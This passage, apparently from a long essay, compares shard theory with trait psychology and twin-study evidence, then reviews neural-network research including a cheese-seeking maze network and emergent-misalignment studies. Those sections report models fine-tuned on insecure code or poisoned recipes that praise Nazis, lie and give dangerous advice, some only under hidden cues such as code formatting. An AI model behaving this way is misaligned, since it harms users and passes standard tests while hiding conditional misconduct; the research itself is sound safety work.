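### Local traits and the charge of unoriginality

Twenty years before shard theory, John Doris proposed a view of character that in some ways resembles it more closely than CAPS does. He argued against what he called globalism, which makes three claims: people who have a trait show it in widely different situations, they show it again when the same kind of situation recurs, and good traits tend to occur together in the same person, as bad ones do. Doris rejects the first and third claims and keeps a version of the second. This leaves only local traits, which he expects to be very narrow, so someone might always help in one situation and never in another that looks almost the same.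 On his view, a personality is a loose collection of local traits, some admirable and others not.

Doris therefore agrees with shard theory that a person can consist of separate tendencies, which Mischel and Shoda deny. But he thinks these tendencies are narrower than shards need to be, since a shard might be active whenever other people are present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris could accept much of CAPS because it leaves open how broad people's traits are. He could accept much of shard theory for the same reason.

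A local trait is easier to establish than a shard. For Doris, someone with a trait will behave accordingly in the relevant conditions with a probability markedly above chance. The best evidence comes from situations that do not favour the behaviour, since being talkative where everybody is talkative is weak evidence of a trait. An observer can check for a local trait by watching what the person does when the situation recurs. A shard is supposed to be a cause of behaviour that particular rewards produced, and seeing the behaviour repeated is not enough to establish its cause or how that cause arose.

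Doris gives the example of a man who is said to be friendly underneath but is so shy that he never does anything friendly. Doris puts the burden of proof on whoever calls him friendly. A shard theorist could say that the man has a friendliness shard that is always outbid by other shards. This might be right, but without a record of the rewards that formed the shard, or some way of detecting it in his brain, there would be no more reason to believe in the shard than in the friendliness.

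Other readers of the 2022 post recognised ideas from elsewhere. One was reminded of a 1999 reinforcement learning method in which a system learns small routines that a higher-level controller switches on and off. Another thought of behavioural economics research on how people construct their preferences when they choose. The most critical of these readers thought most of the theory's claims were true or nearly true, but said that almost none of the true ones were original because they had already appeared in work on predictive processing and on the mind as a group of agents. This reader found the new claims, such as the one about what the genome cannot specify, mostly confused.

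An unoriginal theory can still be true. If several people reached the same idea from different evidence, that would count in its favour, as the reader who knew about lampreys concluded. But Pope and Turner started from reinforcement learning, which neuroscientists also use to describe how animals choose. Some of the agreement therefore comes from a shared starting point, which makes it weaker support for the theory.

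The complaint is also too sweeping. Doris does not explain how local traits form, and CAPS has no rule that connects a particular reward with a particular link. Shard theory's claim that an influence is strongest where reward once strengthened it goes beyond both, although conditioning research had long studied similar effects in animals. John Johnson's objection that CAPS merely relabels beliefs and desires applies only partly to shard theory, since a relabelling would give us no reason to look for a difference between someone who ate sweets on the sofa and someone who ate them in the shop.

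The critical reader's objection to the vocabulary was better founded. New names make older research hard to find, and here that research includes decades of measurements of how much people's behavior changes with the situation. Someone who searched only for work on shards would miss both the evidence for if-then patterns and the evidence that led many psychologists back to broad traits.

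## What the evidence for traits implies for shard theory

Traits regained much of their standing because people's average behaviour in one week correlates strongly with their average in another. Fowers, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*, treat these correlations of .7 to .9 as a strong answer to sceptics such as Mischel and Doris. Shard theory traces behaviour to influences that only some contexts activate. Whether the correlations count against it depends on what besides traits could produce such stable averages.

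### One population, three findings

Suppose we record how friendly several hundred people are in many situations and subtract the average for each situation. What remains of a person's score has three parts:

score = general level + lasting reaction to this situation + error

The general level is Lakey's person effect. The lasting reaction is the part of the person-by-situation effect that recurs, such as being unusually cool towards colleagues. Error is everything specific to one occasion. Suppose general levels account for .2 of the variance, lasting reactions for .3 and error for .5. The correlation between two measurements is the variance they share divided by the total variance of each.

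| Comparison | Variance in common | Total variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One situation with a different one | .20 | 1.00 | .20 |
| Average over 25 situations with average over 25 others | .20 | .20 + .80/25 = .232 | .86 |
| One person's pattern with the same person's pattern later | .30 | .30 + .50 = .80 | .38 |

Averaging over situations shrinks everything except the general level, while the correlation between patterns leaves the general level out.

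Three researchers could study the same people, make no arithmetic errors, and still reach different conclusions about personality. One who compared single situations would find a correlation of .20, close to Mischel's personality coefficient, and might conclude that traits hardly matter. One who first averaged behavior across situations would find .86 and might conclude that traits do matter. One who observed people at a summer camp would find .38 and might conclude that personality consists of if-then patterns.

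### The same figures without a trait

The calculation does not establish what a general level is. In Mischel and Shoda's simulation, people differed in average friendliness although no unit represented it, and shards could produce such differences too. Suppose each person has ten shards that push towards or away from friendliness. Each is active in 40% of situations, and its strength is independent of the others'. On average, four shards are active at work, and 40% of those, or 1.6, are also active at a party. People's tendencies in the two places therefore correlate at 1.6/4, or .4. Error makes up half the variance in behaviour, so behaviour correlates half as strongly, at .20.

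The other two figures also match. The shards account for .5 of the variance, of which .2 (40%) appears as differences in general level and .3 (60%) as lasting reactions. Nobody in this population has an amount of friendliness that operates in every situation, yet averages over 25 situations correlate at .86.

Stable averages therefore do not refute context-triggered values, but they are evidence against the idea that people's shards are all very narrow and unrelated to one another. If each shard were active in only one kind of situation and unrelated to the others, someone's friendliness at work would not predict their friendliness at parties, and averages over two different sets of situations would not correlate.

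Low consistency between situations is not good evidence for shards either. A population in which general levels account for .2 of the variance and error for the other .8 would have no lasting reactions to particular situations, yet it would produce the same correlations of .20 between situations and .86 between averages. Only its profile stability, which would be about zero, would distinguish it from a population with such reactions. The low correlations that started the dispute in the 1920s therefore don't rule out a population of this kind, but the campers' average profile stability of .47 does so for verbal aggression.

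### How wide is a shard?

In the example, consistency depends on how many situations activate a shard. If each shard were active in 10% of situations, the correlation between two situations would be .05, and if each were active in 80%, it would be .40. It might be possible to use real correlations to estimate the share of situations that activate a real shard.

This doesn't work, because narrow shards can produce the same figures as broad ones. Suppose each shard is active in only one kind of situation, but people with one strong friendliness shard tend to have others, so that the strengths of any two friendliness shards correlate at .4. We again get .20, .86 and .38.

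It is also unclear what "40% of situations" means. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) pointed out that psychologists have no representative set of situations in which to sample behaviour, and that this has held back research on if-then profiles. Shard theory has the same problem, because a shard that colleagues activate would seem broad in a study of office life and narrow in a study of families.

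Shard theory gives no rule for how widely the effects of past rewards generalise, though it could predict that rewards in more varied situations produce broader shards. A boy whose jokes earned laughs at home, at school and at football will presumably joke almost anywhere, while a boy whose only audience was his grandmother may joke only with her.

Traits also raise the question of why different kinds of behaviour occur together. People who talk more than others also tend to be more assertive and to seek more company, so psychologists group these behaviours under extraversion. Ten shards for friendliness do not explain why friendliness correlates with other kinds of behaviour. A shard theorist might answer that one reward, the pleasure of other people's attention, strengthened all these behaviours, so a child who finds attention very rewarding will acquire all of them.

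That is plausible for extraversion but harder to extend to conscientiousness. Tidiness, punctuality and hard work do not obviously share an inborn reward. Adults may approve of all three, but they also approve of politeness and generosity, which psychologists usually count as agreeableness.

Trait researchers have not settled the matter either. *Missing compared to what?* quotes a researcher who had helped find genetic influences on extraversion and neuroticism. Twenty-four years later, the researcher wrote that "the structure of personality is inherent in the evolved phenotype" and not the immediate result of genes or environment. This places the clusters in the developed person but does not explain how they arise.

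### The argument from heritability

One child may find attention more rewarding than another does for genetic reasons. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory at length on genetic grounds. He took the theory to mean that everyone inherits much the same few, crude reward circuits and learns everything else, so differences in values should come from family, culture and other experience. But behaviour geneticists have found that almost every characteristic on which people reliably differ is partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variance. Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 characteristics in twins, in which the average heritability was .49. He also cited a heritability of about 40% for political values.

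Most such estimates come from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let A be the share of the variance due to genes and C the share due to surroundings that twins have in common. Identical twins should then correlate A + C, and fraternal twins ½A + C, so

A = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

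Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with their parents. The children rated how much they resembled the people in short descriptions, such as someone who wants to be in charge. The descriptions covered eight values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used list.

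| Value | Identical twins | Fraternal twins of the same sex | Heritability in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .47 | .03 | .47 |
| Benevolence | .45 | .12 | .40 |
| Self-direction | .37 | .19 | .39 |
| Conformity | .39 | .21 | .27 |
| Stimulation | .26 | .21 | .23 |
| Power | .40 | .17 | .21 |
| Hedonism | .26 | .20 | .12 |
| Security | .19 | .15 | .00 |

For self-direction, the simple formula gives 2 × (.37 − .19) = .36, close to the .39 from the full model, which also used the parents' answers and opposite-sex twins. For achievement it gives .88, which cannot be right, because genes should not account for more variance than identical twins share. The full model allows for genes that act only in combination, an effect that identical twins share and fraternal twins mostly do not. With about 130 pairs of each type, the simple formula's estimates also have a standard error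 of about .2, so the order of the values in the table is not very reliable.

The average heritability was .26, or .37 after correcting for measurement error. Other twin studies have produced higher figures. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant estimates ranging from 24.5% to 85.7%. There are exceptions, such as security in the German study. *Values in Middle Childhood* (2016) reports no genetic influence on openness to change, whereas Kandler and colleagues put the heritability of a similar dimension at .41. But Miller is clearly right that people's values are partly heritable.

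### Genes that act through learning

Pope was surprised that Miller read shard theory as a blank-slate theory, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, including values. According to Pope, the theory limits the ways genes can influence values but not the size of their influence. Reward circuits can differ from person to person.

Suppose all the children in a town go to the same parties but differ in how rewarding they find a smile, and these differences are entirely genetic. After some years, some will love company and others will be indifferent to it. A twin study in this town would find that the love of company was completely heritable, even though the children who love company learned to love it.

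Turner gave mathematical ability as a real example. It seems to be heritable, but our ancestors did not do algebra, so evolution is unlikely to have built in a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how, or how quickly, certain brain regions learn, including those that later handle mathematics. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, reports a heritability of .51 for media use. No gene can have evolved to make people use modern media, so the genetic influence must act through something more general.

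Some evidence suggests that the necessary differences exist. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* estimated heritability at .36 for reward dependence (roughly, how much a person responds to social approval) and .50 for the tendency to avoid harm. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found that a score based on genetic variants linked to neuroticism was related to people's priorities across the whole range of Schwartz's values. We would expect this if genes adjusted a few general settings that affected many values at once. But the Swedish figures come from questionnaires rather than measurements of reward circuits, and neither result rules out genes influencing values more directly.

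Pope also argued that breeders could not have domesticated foxes by selecting for tameness unless the foxes differed genetically in their reward circuits. The breeders' success shows that tameness is heritable, but not that genes influence it through reward circuits, which is the point in dispute.

The twin method cannot separate these routes, and it may understate the role of learning. The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that twin models count interactions between genes and twins' shared environment as heritability. If praise at home strongly affects only children with a genetic sensitivity to praise, the model attributes that effect to genes.

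### Could a fear of death be inborn?

Miller also rejected the argument that genes cannot build in a value because they cannot specify where in the brain a concept will end up. Miller replied that genes never have to locate anything in an adult brain. A variant that happens to build a slightly better brain spreads through the population, as variants that build better hearts do. If the argument were sound, it would also show that hearts could not evolve.

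This describes how evolution selects a fear of death but not how a brain develops one. Another commenter pointed out that a baby can blink from birth but cannot want banknotes before learning what they are. Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid in many dangerous situations, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death. Miller used "fear" more broadly, counting a jumping spider's backward-facing eyes as a bodily form of the fear of death because they detect predators coming from behind. Turner could accept that example and still deny that genes can specify such a circuit.

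Even on Turner's narrower claim, genes may have more influence than the juice story suggests. Pope described a possible mechanism in which genes fix the bodily sensation that a brain circuit has to predict, and the circuit learns which thoughts tend to precede that sensation. A circuit that predicts pain might come to respond to the thought of death, although no gene refers to death. If people have many such circuits, they could inherit fairly specific inclinations, and shard theory would differ from Miller's view only in degree.

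### What heritability can decide

Heritability concerns differences between people, so it is weak evidence of how anyone comes to have a value. Nearly everybody has ten fingers because genes direct the growth of hands. But many of the differences in finger number among adults result from accidents, so the heritability of finger number may be quite low. Media use, by contrast, is a learned habit with a high heritability.

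Twin studies also leave out what people have in common. The German children rated benevolence about 4.8 on average and power about 2.4, on a scale from 1 to 6. Heritability estimates don't explain why children generally care more about helping people than about giving orders. Shard theory's stories about juice and friendship are attempts to explain such facts.

The figures rule out the view that people's values differ only because their experiences do. Pope came close to this view on AXRP, but by Pope's own estimate, differences in experience could account for only about half of the variance. The figures also give little support to shard theory, because it is compatible with nearly every result. Pope said that it does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably excludes only extreme genetic determinism.

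The dispute about age has the same weakness. Miller argued that if people learn most of their values, heritability should fall as they gain experience, whereas the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Pope replied that reward shapes people throughout their lives. A new reinforcement learning program acts at random, and its reward function shows in its behaviour only after training. This is a good reply, but a shard theorist could have explained a fall in heritability just as easily. The heritability of personality may even fall with age. Kandler, Bratko and colleagues (2021) note in *How genetic and environmental variance in personality traits shift* that recent studies have reported a decline over the life span, though the findings are inconsistent.

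The small effect of the home is harder to reconcile with shard theory than the heritability figures are. In the German study, parents' non-genetic influence accounted for about 1% of the variance in children's values, and other surroundings that twins shared accounted for about 7%. Parents give much of the praise and punishment a young child receives, so we might expect shared parenting to make siblings more alike. The researchers suggest that siblings may experience the same parental behaviour differently. A scolding might be a punishment for one twin and welcome attention for the other. If so, nobody can tell which events reinforced a child just by watching what the parents did.

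### Value priorities over the years

Researchers who study values with questionnaires use the word "values" more narrowly than Pope and Turner do. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as "broad, trans-situational goals" that guide people's lives. A pull towards juice that arises only when juice is nearby would not count as a value under this definition.

Values in this narrower sense are moderately stable. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students about 19 values four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Over three years, the correlations for students' rank order on each value ranged from .30 for choosing one's own actions to .56 for obeying rules.

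They also correlated each student's whole set of priorities with the same student's later set, and these correlations averaged .66. Part of that stability reflects priorities that most students share. The average for what was distinctive about each student was .45. Bleidorn, Kandler and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic and environmental influences on personality profile stability*, warn that what is typical of people in general probably biases both kinds of score.

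Unlike the campers' if-then profiles, these profiles compare how important many values are to one person, without reference to any situation. A girl's priorities could stay the same for three years even if she acted on them only at school.

Less is known about adults. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, mostly for three months to three years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes the evidence for stability after young adulthood as scarce and largely inconclusive. Surveys that compare age groups at a single time don't help much, because older people also grew up in a different period. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that Schwartz expects adults' values to change after events such as wars, physical decline or the birth of a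 child. Shard theory would also predict that a new baby changes a person's values, because it brings new rewards, but few theories would predict otherwise.

Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, reports that genes and environment both contribute to the stability of people's political ideology, while changes come largely from the environment. A shard theorist could attribute the stability of these values to lasting differences in reward circuits and the changes to new experiences, but the twin data do not identify either cause.

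None of these studies can show whether a value depends on context, because the questionnaires ask about life in general. One item in the German study describes a person who thinks it important to be "polite to other people all the time". A man who values politeness towards customers but not towards his brothers cannot report that difference. Participants also answer in much the same situation every time, while reflecting on what sort of person they are. In shard theory's terms, their answers may reflect the shards that are active during calm reflection and miss those that a quarrel or the sight of biscuits would activate.

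### Values in particular settings

In 2012 Ella Daniel and colleagues had adolescents in Israel and Germany rate how important various values were to them, separately for the family, school and their role as members of their country. Their ratings differed between these settings, and the differences were larger at about age 17 than at about age 11. This is evidence that values can depend on a person's role. But even if every student cares more about achievement at school than at home, the same students could care most about it in both places.

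The closest evidence on how values vary from moment to moment concerns conduct. Fowers and colleagues report that experience sampling of virtues gives the same results as for other traits, with stable averages but a great deal of variation within each person. Conduct is an imperfect guide to values, however, since a father may value patience even as he loses his temper.

Experiments can show whether activating a value changes what people choose. In studies published in 2002, Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland subtly reminded some participants of environmental values before asking them to make consumer choices. The reminder led participants to give more weight to environmental information and choose more environmentally friendly products, but only if these values were central to how they saw themselves. In another study, participants for whom altruistic values were central donated more when the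 researchers made them focus on themselves.

A value therefore seems to influence behaviour only when the person holds it and something in the situation brings it to mind. This is close to what Pope and Turner mean by a contextual influence on decisions, and equally close to a CAPS network in which a situation activates a goal. The experiments did not examine how participants acquired their values, so they cannot show that past rewards produced them. The effects may also be smaller than reported, because subtle reminders of this kind have often failed to influence behaviour when other researchers repeated the experiments.

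## Evidence from trained neural networks

Researchers can record every reward an artificial neural network receives in training, which is impossible with a person, and can then inspect and change its inner workings.

### A network trained to find cheese

The clearest case that shard theorists have offered is a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner proposed and supervised. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. It received a picture of the maze and chose the mouse's next step. During training, it was rewarded whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The cheese always lay within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner, so going to the corner earned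 much the same rewards as going to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then tested the network with cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, and sometimes it passed the cheese by and headed for the corner. To find out what made the difference, they took 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%, which removes more than a third of the errors:

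- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The effect of the last one, the straight-line distance, is odd because a line through the walls has no bearing on how long the journey takes. A planner that aimed only to reach the cheese would count steps. The network seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked, much as a dieter is more tempted by a biscuit on the table than by one in the cupboard.

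The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Shard theory predicts this, because the network had been rewarded only for reaching cheese near that corner. But the mouse was drawn loosely towards the corner and often stopped short of it, so it might sometimes have run into cheese nearby without any separate attraction to cheese.

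Halfway through the network, 128 grids of numbers, called channels, represent the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. If the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. When they set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

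Another edit subtracted the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were not there. A similar edit strengthened the pull towards the corner. The two edits could be applied together without interfering with each other, as one would expect if the two influences were separate. Adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner one had little effect.

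These results are weaker evidence for shards than they first appear. Mini and colleagues think that subtracting the cheese difference probably stops the network from registering cheese at that spot. In shard theory, the location of the cheese belongs to the world model that all shards share, and a cheese shard would be whatever makes the mouse go there. The eleven channels are good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location, but only indirect evidence of a cheese shard.

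Langosco's team had also trained networks with the cheese placed within larger or smaller blocks of the maze. The two networks trained with the smallest blocks (one square and two by two squares) did not pursue cheese outside the top right region, while the other thirteen sometimes did. This fits the idea that more varied rewards produce broader shards. Among those thirteen, however, a larger block did not clearly reduce the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

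The network is tiny by today's standards and could only navigate mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt its maze as "Cheese in the Corner" to test a training method meant to keep networks from learning the wrong goal. Most of the newer evidence on whether networks behave consistently comes from language models.

### One model in many conversations

Developers first train a language model to continue human-written text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to answer as an assistant. Many tests of models' morals are based on the assumption that a model has stable values. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) draws on the person-situation debate to question this assumption.

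In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied how Anthropic's assistant Claude behaved in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each reply, meaning any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to guide the reply.

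"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 values that Claude expressed in conversations. The most common, such as helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and transparency (17.4%), also varied least from task to task. Most of the others were rare, and many appeared mainly in particular tasks. For example, Claude stressed historical accuracy when discussing controversial events and healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice. The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. It expressed the same value as the user in about 20% of cases when it supported the user's values, but in only 1.2% when it strongly resisted them.

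Any adviser mentions boundaries more often when discussing a marriage than when discussing a spreadsheet, so these results may not reflect the few broad shards and many narrow ones that a shard theorist might see in them. An if-then signature would require Claude to stress boundaries more than other advisers do in the same conversations, and Huang and colleagues had data only on Claude. Claude also identified the values in the transcripts, and it may have been quick to find helpfulness because its developers train it to be helpful.

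In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same questions, such as which of two countries has better vibes, in different tasks. The models had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The task affected their choices far more than rewording the question did. On matters of taste, the gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries varied by 1.9 places out of 15 across tasks, compared with 0.4 on matters of fact such as life expectancy.

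In a second experiment with 50 possible outcomes, the models kept the same broad priorities across tasks. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of about 2.5.

All five models favoured the Global South more when writing a video script and the Global North more when they had no task. A shift that every model shares can leave their rank order unchanged. But the models differed in how much their choices varied with the task, which significantly changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33 of 60 comparisons and those of the small Llama 8B in only 15. It is also debatable whether a choice made for somebody else's video is the model's own, since a ghostwriter can praise Peru in a client's travel vlog without changing her own opinion of it.

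The study closest to the psychologists' methods is *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine models on 3,200 short scenarios covering 20 kinds of behaviour, such as keeping things organised or taking financial risks. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action. In the four settings, the model said what it would do itself, gave everyday advice, advised on a task, or carried out the task.

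Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in each setting into halves, as Epstein had split his month into odd and even days. A model's scores on the 20 behaviours in one half correlated .93 on average with its scores in the other. The average correlation between settings was .76, or about .79 after correction for unreliability. The correlation between first-person choices and tasks was only .63, so a model that says it would plan carefully may not do so when given a task.

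These correlations are much higher than the campers' profile stability, but the profiles here cover different behaviours rather than different situations. If nearly all models are more careful with health than with money, their profiles will be similar, so a model's two profiles will correlate highly even if the model is not distinctive. Shared priorities raised the correlations for adolescents' values in the same way.

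### What models report about themselves

Liu and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about the same 20 behaviours. Self-descriptions differed from behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported but seldom did in the scenarios.

A model's descriptions of itself can be consistent without being accurate. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Changing the language shifted the profiles, but the researchers could still identify the models from their answers. By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' scores varied more between retests than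 people's did, and also changed when the items were reworded. The two studies used different models and procedures, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Retesting a model also differs from retesting a person after a month, because nothing has happened to the network in between. A retest with the same wording therefore mainly measures randomness in how the model picks its words.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that models' self-described traits did not consistently predict what they did. The questionnaires might have been the reason, since broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models and four tasks by comparing a Big Five questionnaire with questions about one specific intention, such as how carefully the model meant to turn over cards in a particular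 game. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did better, by an amount that depended on the task and on whether the model answered them in the same conversation as the task.

| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
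| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Implicit stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column is a small test of cross-situational consistency, in which the situations differ in whether a questionnaire came first. Stereotyping hardly depended on the questionnaire, and was stronger when a model had declared a firmer intention to avoid it. Giving in to others depended entirely on the questionnaire, so the self-report had seemed to predict this behaviour only because answering the questions influenced it. A single model can apparently be as consistent as trait theorists would expect in one kind of behaviour and show no consistency in another.

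### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning lets researchers train a model further in one narrow area and look for changes elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it looks as though the training had altered a general trait.

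Some studies have found a possible cause inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal features that represent badly behaved characters, including a "toxic persona" that was especially effective in producing the misconduct. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a small set of such activity patterns is present before the fine-tuning. Suppressing this set throughout the fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

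In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) linked features of this kind to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably cause the misconduct, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did. The model seems to have learned about villains from its original training text, and the fine-tuning makes it act like a villain.

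Unlike the people in Mischel and Shoda's simulation, these models seem to contain something like a trait unit, which pushes behavior the same way in many situations. It is uncertain how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the spread is contested.

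In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues trained models on a belief about the self instead of misconduct. They drew on Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a core belief such as being incapable shapes what people think and notice, how they cope and how they explain events. They trained ten models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions that expressed one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

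The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. It included questions about coping, attention and explanations, none of which the training had covered. On these questions, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect.

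The models' behavior also changed. Those trained to react as if incapable were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing. At most 0.1% of the models' answers to the usual test questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned, so the change was not a mild case of it.

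This comes close to testing whether a personality is connected or a set of separate influences. Training on one part changed the others, as it would in a CAPS network. A single trait underlying all the parts could also explain this, and adding a single direction to an untrained model's activity reproduced part of the effect. But a language model learns from human writing, in which a character who blames himself for missing the bus probably also gives up easily. The spread may therefore reflect how consistent people expect characters to be more than how minds work. Among 515 adults who took a short version of the questionnaire, choosing a belief in one part correlated only .21 with choosing it in another.

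### Training that shows only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that bad training can also change a model's behavior in some contexts but not others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make money quickly, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

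The researchers also trained a model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The test questions had nothing to do with programming, but in one condition the model had to format its answer like code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training | Misaligned, ordinary format | Misaligned, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
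| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

This if-then pattern is broader than a local habit. Training had taught the first model to poison fish, and a mention of the sea then led it to give bad advice about money. The cue seems to activate a whole character, which Dubiński and colleagues call a "conditional persona". Few situations activate it, but it affects many kinds of behaviour. A shard could work the same way, and observers would call it a trait if they varied the behaviour, or a local habit if they varied the situation.

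The mixed training may also suggest why some influences stay narrow. A model trained only on insecure code sees no examples of when to behave differently. With other examples in the mix, it can learn to tell the contexts apart, and a mix with 10% ordinary conversation was enough. Perhaps an influence spreads until other training opposes it, which would supply part of the rule that shard theory lacks for how far the effects of reward generalise. Even after later training on 10,000 good examples, models first trained on insecure code passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

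The cues are also relevant to a difference between CAPS and shard theory. When training examples show bad behaviour, developers sometimes add an instruction that presents it as acceptable, hoping that the model won't misbehave when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that later instructions similar in form could trigger the bad behaviour even if they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a related method. Its cues made no difference before fine-tuning on risky advice, but all of them increased misalignment afterwards, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent the misalignment.

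The models responded more to how closely a cue resembled their training data than to what it meant, which fits shard theory better than CAPS. However, they learned by imitating examples, without any reward, so the results do not test shard theory's account of reinforcement.

### Which measures, and whose personality?

Researchers have applied some of the psychologists' measures to models more thoroughly than others. Split-half and retest checks show that models' averages are stable. Liu and colleagues compared whole profiles between settings, and Kocielnik and colleagues measured consistency between two kinds of conversation. Unlike the camp study, none of these studies calculates profile stability across situations.

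Statistical analysis can hide if-then patterns. *Measure what Matters* (2025) divides the variation in models' answers to situational tests into a part due to the character the model is playing, a part due to the scenario, and a remainder. The remainder includes any distinctive reaction of one character to one scenario. Mischel and Shoda complained that trait researchers had left such reactions in the remainder too. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) adds a separate term for these reactions.

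Other researchers have looked for the patterns inside the network. According to *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), questions on the same topic produce similar activity in "persona neurons". This might be part of an if-then signature, but some separation between topics was to be expected because the analysis searched for the directions that best separated them. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found features for all five Big Five traits, and adjusting them changed the model's responses across a range of situations. This shows that researchers can push a model towards a trait, but not that the trait governs the model's responses without such adjustments.

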